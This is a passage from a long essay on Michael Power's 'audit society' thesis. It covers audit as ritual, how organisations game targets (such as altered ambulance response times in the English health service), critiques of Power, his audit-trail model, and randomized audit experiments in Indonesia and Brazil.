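An honest manager of a sound firm would face the same questions, pay the same fee and almost certainly receive the same clean opinion in either audit. The audits differ in what happens to unsound firms, and investors rarely see that. If investors take every clean opinion to mean a 95% chance that the firm is sound, and lend to all 974 firms that passed the lenient audit, they will expect about 47 of them to be unsound, when 190 actually are.

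Investors cannot correct the mistake by looking at how many firms pass. The lenient audit passes 97.4% of firms, but a perfect audit would do the same if 97.4% of firms were sound. To judge an audit, investors have to ask whether a bad firm would have failed it. If a bad firm would have passed, the clean opinion is a ritual in the everyday sense of an empty formality, however many hours the auditors worked. Answering the question requires some independent knowledge of which firms are bad, which is why field experiments on auditors' honesty compare their reports with separate measurements.

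The calculation leaves out deterrence. Suppose the prospect of the lenient audit frightens half of the unsound firms into putting their affairs in order. Then 900 firms are sound before the audits begin, and a firm that passes has a 90.3% chance of being sound. The audit has done a lot of good, although its opinions still carry almost no information. But this depends on managers overestimating their chance of failing. Once they learn that 95% of unsound firms pass, most of the deterrence should disappear, and sound firms will be paying for an audit that does very little.

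### Can the ritual be useful in itself?

David Hatherly, an accounting scholar, pointed out that audit can restore trust. Trust has often gone before the auditor arrives, though Power's account makes it easy to think that checking drives it out. Suppose the hotel owner hears a rumour that her manager is stealing. Without an audit she might dismiss an honest man, or keep him on and question every bill. An audit gives him a way to clear his name, and afterwards they can work together again. A list of failed audits would miss this benefit. But restoring her trust does not settle whether he deserves it, because a lenient audit would restore her trust in a thief almost as readily as in an honest manager.

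In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe defended rituals on other grounds. He argued that public ceremonies create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. People need common knowledge when each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. His argument is about ritual in general, but it fits a published audit opinion well. Suppose a sound company has ten lenders and will run out of cash if four ask for their money back. Each lender thinks the company is sound but worries that the others might panic. A private letter to each lender would not help much. A published opinion, which each knows the others have read, could stop them from asking for their money and save the company, even if it told none of them anything new about the accounts.

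Here the ritual is useful despite providing little information, because the company was sound and the danger came from the lenders' fear of one another. If the company is insolvent, the same audit opinion keeps them lending while the losses grow. A lenient audit creates common knowledge only that the company has passed, and lenders who treat this as common knowledge that it is sound are all making the mistake in the table.

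In *Auditing of AI* (2023), Jakob Mökander, a researcher on AI governance, reads Power's phrase "ritual of verification" favourably, as a model that the auditing of AI can learn from. He accepts that the main function of a financial audit is to produce comfort, and that it may be impossible to remove every risk from AI. But he argues that regular audits with an open procedure can still build trust between parties with competing interests. A hospital that buys diagnostic software, for example, cannot examine it as closely as the developer can, and might find it easier to deal with a developer that goes through the same known checks as its rivals. This is a reasonable argument for having a procedure when certainty is impossible, but it doesn't establish that dangerous software would fail the checks. Without that assurance, the hospital may be safer if it stays suspicious.

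Mökander himself warns that safety audits can turn into box-ticking and create a false sense of security, which makes accidents more likely. He also contrasts audits that firms sell to provide reassurance with the audit studies of social scientists, which often set out to expose injustice. In one, researchers answered job advertisements with invented résumés that differed only in the names. Those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call back than those with black-sounding names. The employers had not hired the researchers and did not know they were being tested, so they could not have improved the result by preparing their paperwork.

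## What does auditing do to the organisations being audited?

Unlike the employers who received the invented résumés, an organisation under audit knows it is being tested, and can usually work out what the auditor will look for. Power described two responses. In decoupling, staff keep the paperwork that the auditor reads separate from the work, so the audit changes little. In colonization, they reshape the work to suit the audit, and in time may come to think about the work in the auditor's terms.

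Suppose the hotel owner tells her manager to get a certificate showing that breakfast reaches every table within twenty minutes. If he decouples, he pays a clerk to fill in plausible delivery times the week before the auditor comes. The cook carries on as before, but the owner has paid for the clerk and the auditor and now believes something false about her kitchen. If the audit colonizes the kitchen, the cook meets the limit by making the toast in advance and dropping omelettes from the menu. The owner can rely on the recorded times, but the breakfast is worse.

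Either response can also do some good. A cook who ignores a foolish rule protects the guests from it, and a kitchen that used to keep guests waiting for an hour may need to change.

### Keeping the paperwork apart from the work

The idea of decoupling comes from two sociologists at Stanford, John Meyer and Brian Rowan. Researchers kept finding that people at work ignored many of their organisation's official rules and plans. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why organisations went on adding more of them. Their argument has five steps:

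1. People in modern societies share beliefs about what a proper organisation contains, such as a safety department or a personnel office. These are the "myths" whose language Power borrowed.
2. An organisation that adopts these features wins support from banks, courts, governments and its own staff, whether or not the features are useful. One that does without them looks negligent. A firm may commission economic analyses that nobody reads or believes, because they reassure investors and help managers show after a failure that they were prudent.
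3. General rules often fit a particular job badly, and they can contradict one another. A curriculum that the government requires may not suit the pupils in the room.
4. Managers who enforced every rule and measured every result would bring these conflicts into the open. They therefore keep the official structure and let staff do the work as circumstances require.
5. The organisation keeps running because people inside and outside it assume that everyone is competent and acting in good faith. Inspection threatens that assumption, so organisations keep it to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony.

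Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. Staff committed to the organisation often sort out its problems informally, and the show of confidence may be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts. Meyer and Rowan take no position in the article on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse than others. The article is theoretical, with illustrations and proposals for studies, such as an experiment on whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include economic projections.

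Decoupling should be most common where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers can judge a car more easily than they can judge whether a school has taught a pupil well. Schools and hospitals are near this end of Meyer and Rowan's scale, and auditing spread to both in Britain.

Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to avoid inspection and outside bodies to accept their credentials at face value, whereas Power described a society that demanded more and more checking. The two accounts are compatible if audit has itself become something that a proper organisation must have. A university can then open a quality office to deal with the auditors, without most of its lecturers having to meet them.

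### When the work changes to suit the audit

A quality office gives an organisation little protection when outsiders judge the work itself and money depends on the result. British funding bodies ran the Research Assessment Exercise every few years between 1986 and 2008, and a department's funding depended partly on the grade its panel gave it. In the 1996 exercise, a department could submit up to four publications for each researcher, and in England the two lowest grades earned no research money. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) observed that universities had little choice but to cut or close departments that lost their funding this way.

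A historian planning a book that would take ten years now had a reason to write four articles instead, and a colleague who had published nothing since getting a permanent post had a reason to start publishing. Both changed their work to suit the exercise, and the panel could count both changes as success, but it could not tell from the grades whether the historian's readers were better off.

In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern observed that audits of higher education dealt less with students' education than with the institution's arrangements for providing it. In her view, audit does more than monitor, because it "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". She also noted that higher education had helped to create such practices, so she did not present universities simply as victims.

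The essay is now best known for the sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree, or 2:1. The more people expect students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had called it Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart's own version came from British attempts to control inflation through the money supply. He noticed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control.

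Strathern's example supports the claim that a target can make a measure less useful without making the work worse, though people often quote her sentence as if every target spoils the work. If more students get a 2:1 because they have learned more, the teaching has improved even though employers have lost a way to rank them. But the share of students with a 2:1 could rise by the same amount because examiners have become more generous, with no improvement at all. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to use a measure that nobody was aiming at, perhaps by asking examiners to mark a mix of old and new exam scripts without knowing the year.

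### Eight minutes to reach a patient

Figures from the English health service show what happens when a measure carries heavy penalties. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) studied the star ratings that the government introduced in 2001. Each local health organisation, or trust, received a yearly rating that combined about 50 kinds of targets. Managers whose trusts did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs.

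From 1996, ambulance trusts were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some managed only 40%. The government made this a key target for the star ratings from 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

Some of the improvement was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, a government inspectorate, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of calls falls fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes. Trusts also disagreed about which calls counted, classing anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls as life-threatening.

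A manager can meet a target by altering only a few records. Suppose a trust receives 1,000 life-threatening calls and must reach 750 of the patients within eight minutes, but reaches only 705. If the manager relabels 45 calls that took between eight and nine minutes as on time, the trust meets its target, but no patient gets help any sooner.

There were also strong allegations that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns. Suppose 700 of 1,000 calls come from a town and 300 from villages. At first, ambulances reach 75% of the town's patients and 60% of the villagers in time, which makes 525 + 180 = 705. After the move, they reach 90% in the town and 40% in the villages, which makes 630 + 120 = 750, so the trust again meets its target, this time with accurate records.

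Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until they were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, not that the targets had failed. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they offer a comparison. In March 2003, virtually nobody in England had officially been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10%, 16% and 22% in the other three countries. Patient surveys also suggest that emergency care got faster, though by less than the official figures implied.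 The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96%.

Targets are different from audits. A target is a level of performance set in advance, usually with a reward or penalty attached, and an auditor may or may not check whether the reported figures are true. The health service had plenty of targets but no systematic audit of the figures, many of which came from the trusts that the government was rating. Bevan and Hood called this an "audit hole" and wanted the government to fill it. Much of what they knew about cheating came from auditors and inspectors. The Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19, including deliberate misreporting at three.

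Their study is therefore poor evidence that auditing harms organisations. It bears on Power's argument because an audit works much like a target once its result decides an organisation's funding or its managers' careers, as the Research Assessment Exercise did. It also shows how much an audit of records can miss:

| What managers did | Were the recorded times true? | What would reveal the problem |
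|---|---|---|
| Changed response times to under eight minutes | No | Checking reported times against the original call logs |
| Moved ambulance depots to towns (alleged) | Yes | Separate response times for rural patients |
| Kept patients in ambulances outside the hospital | Yes, if the clock started at the door | Timing from the ambulance's arrival |
| Cancelled follow-up eye appointments | Yes | Reports of harm to existing patients |

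An auditor who compared the times with the logs would have caught the first of these and given the eye hospital a clean opinion. Bevan and Hood therefore also recommended random visits and some uncertainty about how the government would monitor performance. They compared this to speed cameras, since a driver may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. They hoped these measures would reduce gaming but did not expect to eliminate it.

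### Can accountability reduce trust?

In the 2002 Reith Lectures, a yearly series on BBC radio, O'Neill adopted Power's phrase "audit explosion" and argued more broadly that the new systems of accountability might be damaging the trust they were supposed to restore.

In her account, each profession has a proper aim, such as caring for patients or teaching pupils, that cannot be reduced to targets. Officials choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure and control, and even the people who devise them know that they are stand-ins for that aim. But the indicators still affect behaviour. A school has a reason to pick the exam board with the easier papers, even if its syllabus is worse. Doctors spend time on records that they could have spent listening to patients, partly to protect themselves against far-fetched complaints. The public then blames professionals for responding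 to incentives as the government required.

O'Neill also thought these measures really made professionals accountable to regulators, government departments and funders. Officially, professionals were accountable to the public, which could read the league tables and use the complaints procedures. A patient might reasonably trust a doctor less on learning that the doctor was working to satisfy regulators or funders.

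Her evidence that trust had suffered was that reports of mistrust grew in the same years as accountability did. This is weak evidence, for reasons she gave herself. People who tell pollsters that they do not trust hospital consultants still get cross when their operations are delayed, and she doubted there was good evidence that trust had fallen at all. Scandals could also have caused both the mistrust and the extra auditing, as the collapse of BCCI probably did. The lectures describe a plausible way for accountability to damage trust, and the English hospitals confirm that it can create perverse incentives, but neither shows that audits made the public more suspicious.

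In a later talk, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill put less weight on trust and more on trustworthiness, meaning whether people deserve to be trusted. An audit that encourages people to trust the untrustworthy is not worth having. By this standard, an audit that destroys the hotel owner's faith in a thieving manager has succeeded. O'Neill asked whether a system of accountability leads people to perform in a more trustworthy way, and whether it helps outsiders decide whom to trust. A system can pass one test and fail the other. A hospital might become safer but describe its progress in a report that no patient can follow. A school league table is easy to read, but it may treat top grades in all subjects as equally hard to get.

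### Telling a good change from a harmful one

Power accepted that auditing could open closed professions to question and make people think about their objectives. Outside questioning could have helped at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where very high numbers of children died after heart surgery in the 1990s. The hospital did not try to conceal the evidence, and some of its staff were distressed by the deaths. Bevan and Hood suggest that visiting inspectors might have discovered the problem, because staff often tip off inspection teams. Surgeons could have objected that such a visit interfered with their professional judgement, but its purpose would have been to question that judgement. Questioning a profession helps only if outsiders ask about the right things, however, and Bevan and Hood note that the deaths at Bristol would not have damaged the hospital's star rating.

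Universities offer a milder example of the other benefit. According to Times Higher Education's *Audit's deep confusion* (1997), the first audits of Britain's older universities found that they had very few institution-wide ways of assuring quality, and forced them to think about it in a much more focused way. A department that has to write down what its students should learn may discover that three courses cover the same material and none teaches statistics. The department benefits from this exercise even if the auditor never reads the document, but not if someone copies the document from another department.

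Telling a good change from a harmful one again requires a measure that the audit does not use. For ambulances, researchers could count how many patients survive a cardiac arrest, in villages as well as towns. If the audited figure and survival both improve, the change is probably good. If only the audited figure improves, staff may have changed little except the records. If survival gets worse, the audit may be drawing effort away from patients. One study that Bevan and Hood cited made this kind of comparison and found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the clinical quality of their adult critical care. Research is harder to judge, because it may take twenty years to find out whether the historian's book would have been worth more than the four articles.

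Complaints from the people being audited are useful evidence that auditing does harm, but they do not prove it. O'Neill's argument assumes that professionals have a reasonable sense of their proper aims and will pursue them if left alone. Many do, but a lecturer who neglects students for research may also see an audit of teaching as an attack on their real work.

People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a change is harmful. In the constructed example of the depots, ambulances reach 105 more patients in the town within eight minutes and 60 fewer in the villages. An auditor can confirm these numbers, but cannot determine from them whether a gain of 45 patients overall justifies making the villagers wait longer. Ministers who set a target that counts every call equally favour the town in this case, whether or not they mean to.

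## Is there really an audit society?

In his 2019 article, Power cites Bevan and Hood's study of the English health service among the evidence that an "explosion of accounting and auditing" has damaged organisations. But the figures in that study came from targets that nobody systematically audited. If those figures count as evidence for an audit society, the term must cover much more than auditing. Critics have raised this problem since 2000, along with doubts about Power's history and his choice of cases. Power has answered some of these criticisms and conceded others, and the 2019 article revises part of his theory.

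### Measures that nobody audits

Before Maltby complained that Power never defines audit, Humphrey and Owen (2000) had taken issue with his definition in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, a critical but constructive review of his book. Power replied the same year, in *Second Thoughts*, that the word's vagueness is part of what has to be explained.

That answer cannot show that the practice of auditing has grown along with the word. Power also accepted in the essay that the word might have lost importance since he wrote the book, and argued that his points applied to other kinds of monitoring. If the thesis is meant to hold whether the word becomes more or less common, the word's popularity cannot be much evidence for it.

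Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000), in *In Search of the Audit Society*, examined how auditing was practised in health care, the police and schools. They read official and unofficial reports and interviewed auditors, inspectors and people under audit. They found many measures that nobody audited, and they saw a "mess" rather than the system Power described. Because inspection and self-assessment were also growing, they preferred the term "performance measurement society", with audit as one part of it. They still thought public sector audit was increasingly questionable, and they disputed common beliefs about how visible it was to the public and how much it improved services.

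Power replied that people can design a measure for audit even if nobody ever audits it. A teacher might record every pupil's reading age on a fixed date, in a standard form, in case an inspector asks. If no inspector comes, she has still spent an afternoon preparing for one. This seems right, but it means that a checkable record supports Power's argument only if somebody made it, or changed its form, because they expected a check. Ambulance controllers, for example, log the time of each call because they need to know which crews are free, and they would do so even if there were no auditors.

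Cumming's (2014) doctoral thesis on the health service in Scotland, *‘The Audit Society’ in action*, starts from the premise that performance assessment there is evidence of Power's audit society. Bowerman and colleagues had already disputed this inference.

The "mess" is less of a problem for Power's argument. *Speaking softly without big sticks* (2003), a paper on public sector audit, also doubts that financial control in government forms a coherent whole, since the public audit bodies are only one part of it. But it suggests that these bodies can still steer how organisations control themselves, despite having little ability to punish anyone. Power's "control of control" could therefore exist without anyone having planned a system.

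Humphrey and Owen also questioned Power's account of why auditing grew and how it relates to performance measurement. Ministers may have wanted to manage by numbers first and then needed someone to check them. Alternatively, as in Power's account, the need for something checkable may have determined what was measured. The English health service, with its unaudited targets, fits the first explanation better, while the publication lists that university departments compile for grading fit Power's, so there may be no general answer.

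### An age of trust, and an older history of audit

In 1994 Power wrote of a world in which action "can no longer be coordinated by trust alone". Maltby asks when trust alone was ever enough. The English Exchequer, which collected the king's revenue, had a powerful system of audit by the late 1170s. This also counts against Power's claim that company audit was the model for other kinds of audit, since government audit is much older than the limited company.

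Nineteenth-century towns are another awkward case for the audit society thesis. Auditors elected by the ratepayers, district auditors appointed by the government and professional accountants all competed to audit the new municipal corporations. Each group defended its claim by appealing to democracy, efficiency or expertise. By 1974, when the corporations disappeared, the accountants audited about two-thirds of them, but reaching that share had taken well over a century, and the other third never adopted their model.

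Maltby's best example is the cotton companies of Oldham in the mid-nineteenth century. Each shareholder had one vote, ordinary shareholders did the auditing, and the local newspapers printed the audited accounts. The audit was part of how shareholders ran their own companies, so it is hard to see it as a symptom of lost trust. By the end of the century, larger investors had bought out these shareholders and preferred financial controls and inside knowledge to audits.

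Power does not believe in a lost age of trust. In a 2003 essay that Maltby quotes, he describes a typical auditee who "knows the past was far from being a golden age" but still despairs of the auditing. His thesis requires only that the amount or kind of checking has changed since about 1980, and nothing that happened in Oldham rules that out. The history does weaken the assumption that an audit means trust has failed. Hatherly had already questioned that assumption for a different reason, that audits can restore trust.

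### The people who want more auditing

Power explained how auditors and regulators both gain when the public expects too much of an audit. Maltby complains that he overlooked everyone else. Investors, suppliers and employees of a failing company could have cut their losses if the auditors had warned them in time, and would like better audits rather than fewer. Charities and trade unions regularly demand audits of how companies treat their workers and neighbours, which companies regularly resist. Even an audit that a company pays for can produce findings it doesn't welcome. In 1997 Ernst & Young, auditing for Nike, reported lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam.

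Power gives a partial answer in his 1994 chapter, where he writes that the audit society "idealizes 'independent validation' without public transparency". The workers in Vietnam benefit from an audit only if someone who will act on the findings reads them. But this is an argument for publishing audits, not against carrying them out.

Maltby then considers who is complaining. The auditee in Power's 2003 essay has years of training, her own filing cabinets and a sense that nobody trusts her as an expert any more. Maltby concludes that the whole literature is "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". This is unfair as a reply to any particular complaint, because a doctor who resents an audit may still be right that it is useless. It is a fairer criticism of the evidence as a whole, since academics and doctors write articles about being audited, while patients rarely write articles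 about audits that saved them. Power made this imbalance worse in 2003 when he wrote that researchers should gather evidence of negative consequences. Researchers who look only for harm will find some, but they won't learn whether the benefits were larger.

Humphrey and Owen ended their review by considering how auditing might play a more positive part in society than Power generally allowed. Power came closer to their view in 2019.

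### Did auditing grow outside Britain?

*Second Thoughts* concedes that many of the book's claims still needed evidence, particularly the claim that the audit explosion extended beyond Britain. Christopher Hood led a comparison of public management in eight countries, published in 2004. According to Maltby, it found that the role of audit had not increased dramatically and had even declined. Hood and colleagues called the audit explosion thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that Power had chosen a case that fitted his thesis.

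The claim is safer for Britain. In 2019 Power wrote that there were "certainly more auditors, evaluators and overseers", and cited a 1998 study of regulation inside British government, also by Hood and colleagues. The two findings are compatible if Britain was unusual. But then a general explanation, such as modern societies' need for comfort, does not easily account for the countries that had the same need and did not add more audits.

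In his 2024 retrospective, Power presents his model of the audit trail, published online in 2019 and in print in 2021, as an answer to critics of his British focus, his choice of cases and his lack of a mechanism. The model addresses only the lack of a mechanism. It describes how auditing takes hold in one university, so it cannot show how many countries this has happened in.

### How a sceptic comes to collect the evidence

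Power wanted the model to explain why people help to extend a system they criticise. Meyer and Rowan had expected people to protect their work from outside demands by keeping the paperwork separate from it. Yet researchers who studied American law schools found deans who thought rankings undermined their schools' values but still gave more and more attention to the figures behind them, such as how many graduates found jobs. Some were even proud of the results.

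Power's answer begins with what he calls primary traces, which are simple, standardised records of work, such as a tick on a checklist or a score on a questionnaire. Staff add them up into reports on the whole organisation, which others may compress further into ratings and rankings. Power thought researchers had studied the reports and rankings closely but neglected the people who make the records.

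He illustrates the process with a story that he calls "not entirely fictional". The head of a company emails a university researcher to say that her published work helped him improve the company's management. She is proud of the email and thinks little more about it. Then her university has to start reporting on the impact of its research outside academia.

1. The dean presses her to write a case study, with the email as evidence. She thinks "impact" is a crude idea, because research benefits society in many indirect ways, including through teaching. She complies because she must. People at this stage criticise the records openly and may keep them separate from their real work.
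2. A newly appointed "chief impact officer" helps her with the case study, and outside assessors give it the highest score. The dean says he shares her misgivings, congratulates her anyway and receives a bonus for the university's result. Colleagues begin to describe her as an "impactful" researcher. People at this stage still criticise the records, but want to improve them instead of getting rid of them.
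3. She now looks for such emails, edits them so that they would satisfy an inspector, and advises her colleagues on doing the same. She no longer needs much pressure from the dean.

Power describes two forces acting on her. The push is her resistance to a crude description of her work, and the pull is the attraction of seeing her performance set down as a fact that other people recognise. He compares the pull to the pleasure academics take in being cited, even when they think citation counts are a bad measure. Each time she produces a record, the system for handling records grows, the results look more like plain facts, and objecting takes more effort and could lose her the job. This strengthens the pull and weakens the push. Power calls the quality of being taken as a fact "facticity", and stresses that it has little to do with accuracy, so even a false number can have it.

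Learning to report impact also gets her used to the more general idea that good work leaves evidence, so she will probably object less when the university asks for evidence of diversity or sustainability. She could keep this habit even if the government abolished impact reporting. This is how Power explains the spread of auditing from one subject to another without a new order from above each time.

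Somewhat ironically, LSE records Power's influence on MPs and auditors in an impact case study, where it also notes that the terms "Audit Society" and "Audit Explosion" have entered policy discourse.

Power names several conditions that should speed the process up or slow it down. Records that fit the existing work meet less resistance. Airline pilots accept their take-off checklists because pilots usually design them, and completing a checklist makes the aircraft safer while leaving a record for an auditor. Fear of blame should speed the process up. After the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required American companies to account for their internal controls, and companies and their advisers produced far more documentation than the law demanded. The standing of the people who run the system also matters. A risk manager whose reports protect the directors from prosecution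 can insist on records, while a diversity officer may have only the attendance certificates from a half-day course. Power also suggests that people who rate restaurants and count their own steps will object less to being measured at work.

### Habit or reward?

Rewards and penalties explain the story more simply, and Power describes most of them. The researcher gets praise and standing, the dean gets a bonus, and critics risk their jobs. Under those conditions, even someone who didn't care about seeing herself in the figures would start collecting emails. The model adds to this explanation only if people keep producing records after the rewards and penalties are gone.

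That could be checked if a government stopped funding universities according to impact but left them free to keep collecting evidence of it. If rewards were the whole explanation, most departments would stop collecting it within a few years. If Power is right, many would carry on, and those that had done it longest would be the most reluctant to stop. Researchers would have to follow the same people throughout, because if the lecturers who hated impact reporting left the university, those who remained would seem to have come round to it even if nobody had changed their mind.

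Power calls his propositions testable, and the ones about blame, fit and internal power are, but he is more protective of the general claim. He finds it difficult to imagine a workplace with none of the conditions that favour audit trails, and counts this in the theory's favour. He adds that even if one existed and resisted, this would not necessarily weaken the general logic of the audit trail, which makes it hard to know what evidence would. He does acknowledge that the model simplifies people, and that their critical reflection is unlikely to disappear completely.

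The same mechanism explains the benefits of auditing that Power describes in the article and had not expected to find. He draws on the sociologist Philip Selznick, who warned in the 1950s that organisations tend to care more about methods than goals, but who also thought that an aim achieves nothing until someone builds it into a routine. A questionnaire on student satisfaction may push teachers towards whatever students enjoy, but it also makes the university discuss the students' experience. The Sarbanes-Oxley paperwork was excessive, but in Power's view it eventually made internal controls visible to the public.

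This partly answers Maltby's complaint that the thesis forgets the people who benefit from audits. It also makes the thesis much less alarming than it was in 1994, because the model does not predict whether an audit will do more good than harm in a given case.

### Traces that nobody prepared

The researcher knows that she is producing evidence, whereas someone who carries a phone through a town leaves a record of the journey without preparing it for anyone. In *Theorizing the economy of traces*, Power (2022) compares his own theory, which he calls "analog", with Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, in which companies profit from data about people's behaviour. He thinks that both describe an economy of traces, in which digital platforms increasingly shape organisations, data systems shape the people in them, and accounting turns into data analysis. He proposes a field called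 "traceology" to study how these records form organisations, people and knowledge. In his *Afterword* of the same year, Power asks how far the 1997 argument needs adjusting as a result.

The audit-trail model may need a lot of revision, because it depends on people who make records for a purpose and are changed by doing so. A phone's location history involves no such effort. Power saw this difficulty in 2019 but left the question open. Blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter, could extend the audit trail to things like individual catches of fish. But if analysts can combine any data with any other data to make predictions, organisations may no longer need reports built up from agreed records, and the model would then explain much less.

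The extension also makes the problem of definition worse. "Audit" was already vague in 1994, and "trace" covers nearly everything a computer stores. An internet company tracks its users for its own benefit, whereas an auditor gives an opinion that someone else relies on. Treating the two as the same thing makes it hard to say anything specific about either.

In his 2026 essay, Power warns that the human auditor could become a "de-skilled" curator of analytical models. Ferry, Midgley and Ahrens studied Britain's national audit body in *Auditing, the State and Democracy in a "New" Machine Age of Digitalization* and found that its auditing had become more digital, but had changed less than enthusiasts had promised. Its legal mandate, its capacity and the way it reports limited the change. Power's warning about an extreme case can still be useful, but it shouldn't be read as a description of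 current practice at that body.

### Measuring how much of a society is audit

Power suggests in the 2019 article that one could measure the intensity of the audit society by the share of all work that is "audit work", by which he means representing, reporting and evaluating performance. This measure is probably the most useful idea in his replies, because a researcher could use it to find that a country is not an audit society, or has stopped being one.

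Measuring how much time people spend on audit work would be difficult. Suppose a nurse works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them on records, with seven hours going to notes the next shift needs and three to forms that only an outside reviewer will read. Audit work takes 25% of her time if all the records count and 7.5% if only the forms do. The narrower figure is closer to Power's argument, but it requires a researcher to work out which records she would still make if no outsider read them. If the hospital bought software that filled in the forms for her, her time on audit work would fall to almost nothing while the ward became easier to audit, so a researcher would have to count the records as well as the hours.

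With such a measure, researchers could choose a set of countries before knowing how much auditing each had, follow them for a decade or two, and see whether audit work grew most where Power's causes were strongest. This would address bias in the choice of cases, which no model can do. They could also test whether audit work rises after scandals, as he supposes, and whether it later falls. His 1994 claim that a reduction in auditing had become "literally unthinkable" would be hard to defend if several countries had reduced it, and the eight-country study suggests that some may have.

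Measures of this kind can't settle whether the extra work is worth doing. A country where nurses spend 7.5% of their time on forms for outsiders might have safer hospitals than one where they spend none, or its hospitals might be no safer and its nurses more tired. To find out, researchers have to compare what happens to patients, pollution or public money with and without the audits.

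## What do audits achieve when their results are measured?

Comparing organisations with and without audits can mislead, because well-run organisations may volunteer for audits and governments often send auditors where they already suspect trouble. Some economists have dealt with this by assigning audits at random, so that a later difference between the groups probably comes from the audit.

### The threat of an audit

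In 2003, an Indonesian government programme was giving thousands of villages money for small building projects. The most common project was covering a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel so that people could use it in the rainy season. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. Its members could steal by recording more rocks than they had bought, or by claiming wages for neighbours who had worked for nothing.

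In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied 608 villages that were about to build roads. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. Olken chose 283 of the villages by a lottery among subdistricts. These villages learned before they bought any materials that the agency would certainly audit them. The auditors would inspect the road and the accounts, then read out their findings at a public meeting.

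To estimate what each road had cost, a separate team of engineers dug ten holes in it and measured the layers. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand blows off the lorry even on an honest project, so Olken built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost. He counted any spending the village claimed above the estimated cost as missing.

In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on the main materials and labour was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The size of the effect depends somewhat on the statistical method. In one version, the gap shrinks from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8, which could be due to chance. Olken puts the average effect at about eight points. In the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, he concluded that this more than justified the cost of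 the audits.

The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits. An earlier round had reached only one village in each subdistrict, and the effect in those villages did not differ significantly from the effect in the others. People therefore seem to have stolen less because they expected an audit, rather than because an auditor had made them correct anything.

The audit reports suggest why about a fifth of the money still went missing. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, which could embarrass a village head but would rarely lead to a conviction. Half of the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly, and 38% had not followed the rules on inviting bids.

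This looks like the kind of audit Power criticised, but Olken also compared the auditors' scores with the engineers' measurements. Villages with better administration scores had less money missing, by 5.5 percentage points for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). The auditors' scores for the road's physical condition had no clear link to the missing money. Paperwork was the better clue in these villages, perhaps because a team that has bought fewer rocks than it claims will struggle to produce receipts.

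Olken suspects that the audits also led officials to replace some theft with favouritism. Auditors did not check whom the team had hired, and relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in villages that expected an audit. However, an official nervous about the audit might also hire relatives because he trusts them to work hard.

In some villages Olken tried a different remedy, handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which the team accounted for its spending. Attendance rose by about 40% and fewer wages went missing, but the total amount missing hardly changed. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on his experiment and found that the invitations did reduce losses, but only in villages where no audit was planned. Where an audit was planned, villagers may have left the checking to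 the auditors. If so, part of what an audit achieves only replaces checks that people would otherwise make themselves.

Brazil's federal government has used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) used this lottery to compare municipalities that had already been audited with those that had not. The sample covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary from IDP, a Brazilian university. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely.

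This 8% reduction is much smaller than Olken's eight percentage points. A fall of 8% would take missing spending from 27.7% to about 25.5%, whereas in Olken's villages it fell to 19.2%. The Brazilian measure also comes from the auditors' own reports, so a mayor who had learned to hide corruption better would look more honest. On the other hand, the Brazilian effect persisted after an audit was over, while Olken's villagers were still expecting one.

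Avis and colleagues used a model of politicians' incentives to work out why corruption fell, and concluded that politicians mostly feared consequences other than losing an election. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied the officials who work under these politicians and found less change. In the short run, only management practices improved, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

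### When a factory hires its own auditor

The Indonesian and Brazilian auditors worked for the government, but much more often the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of changing this arrangement.

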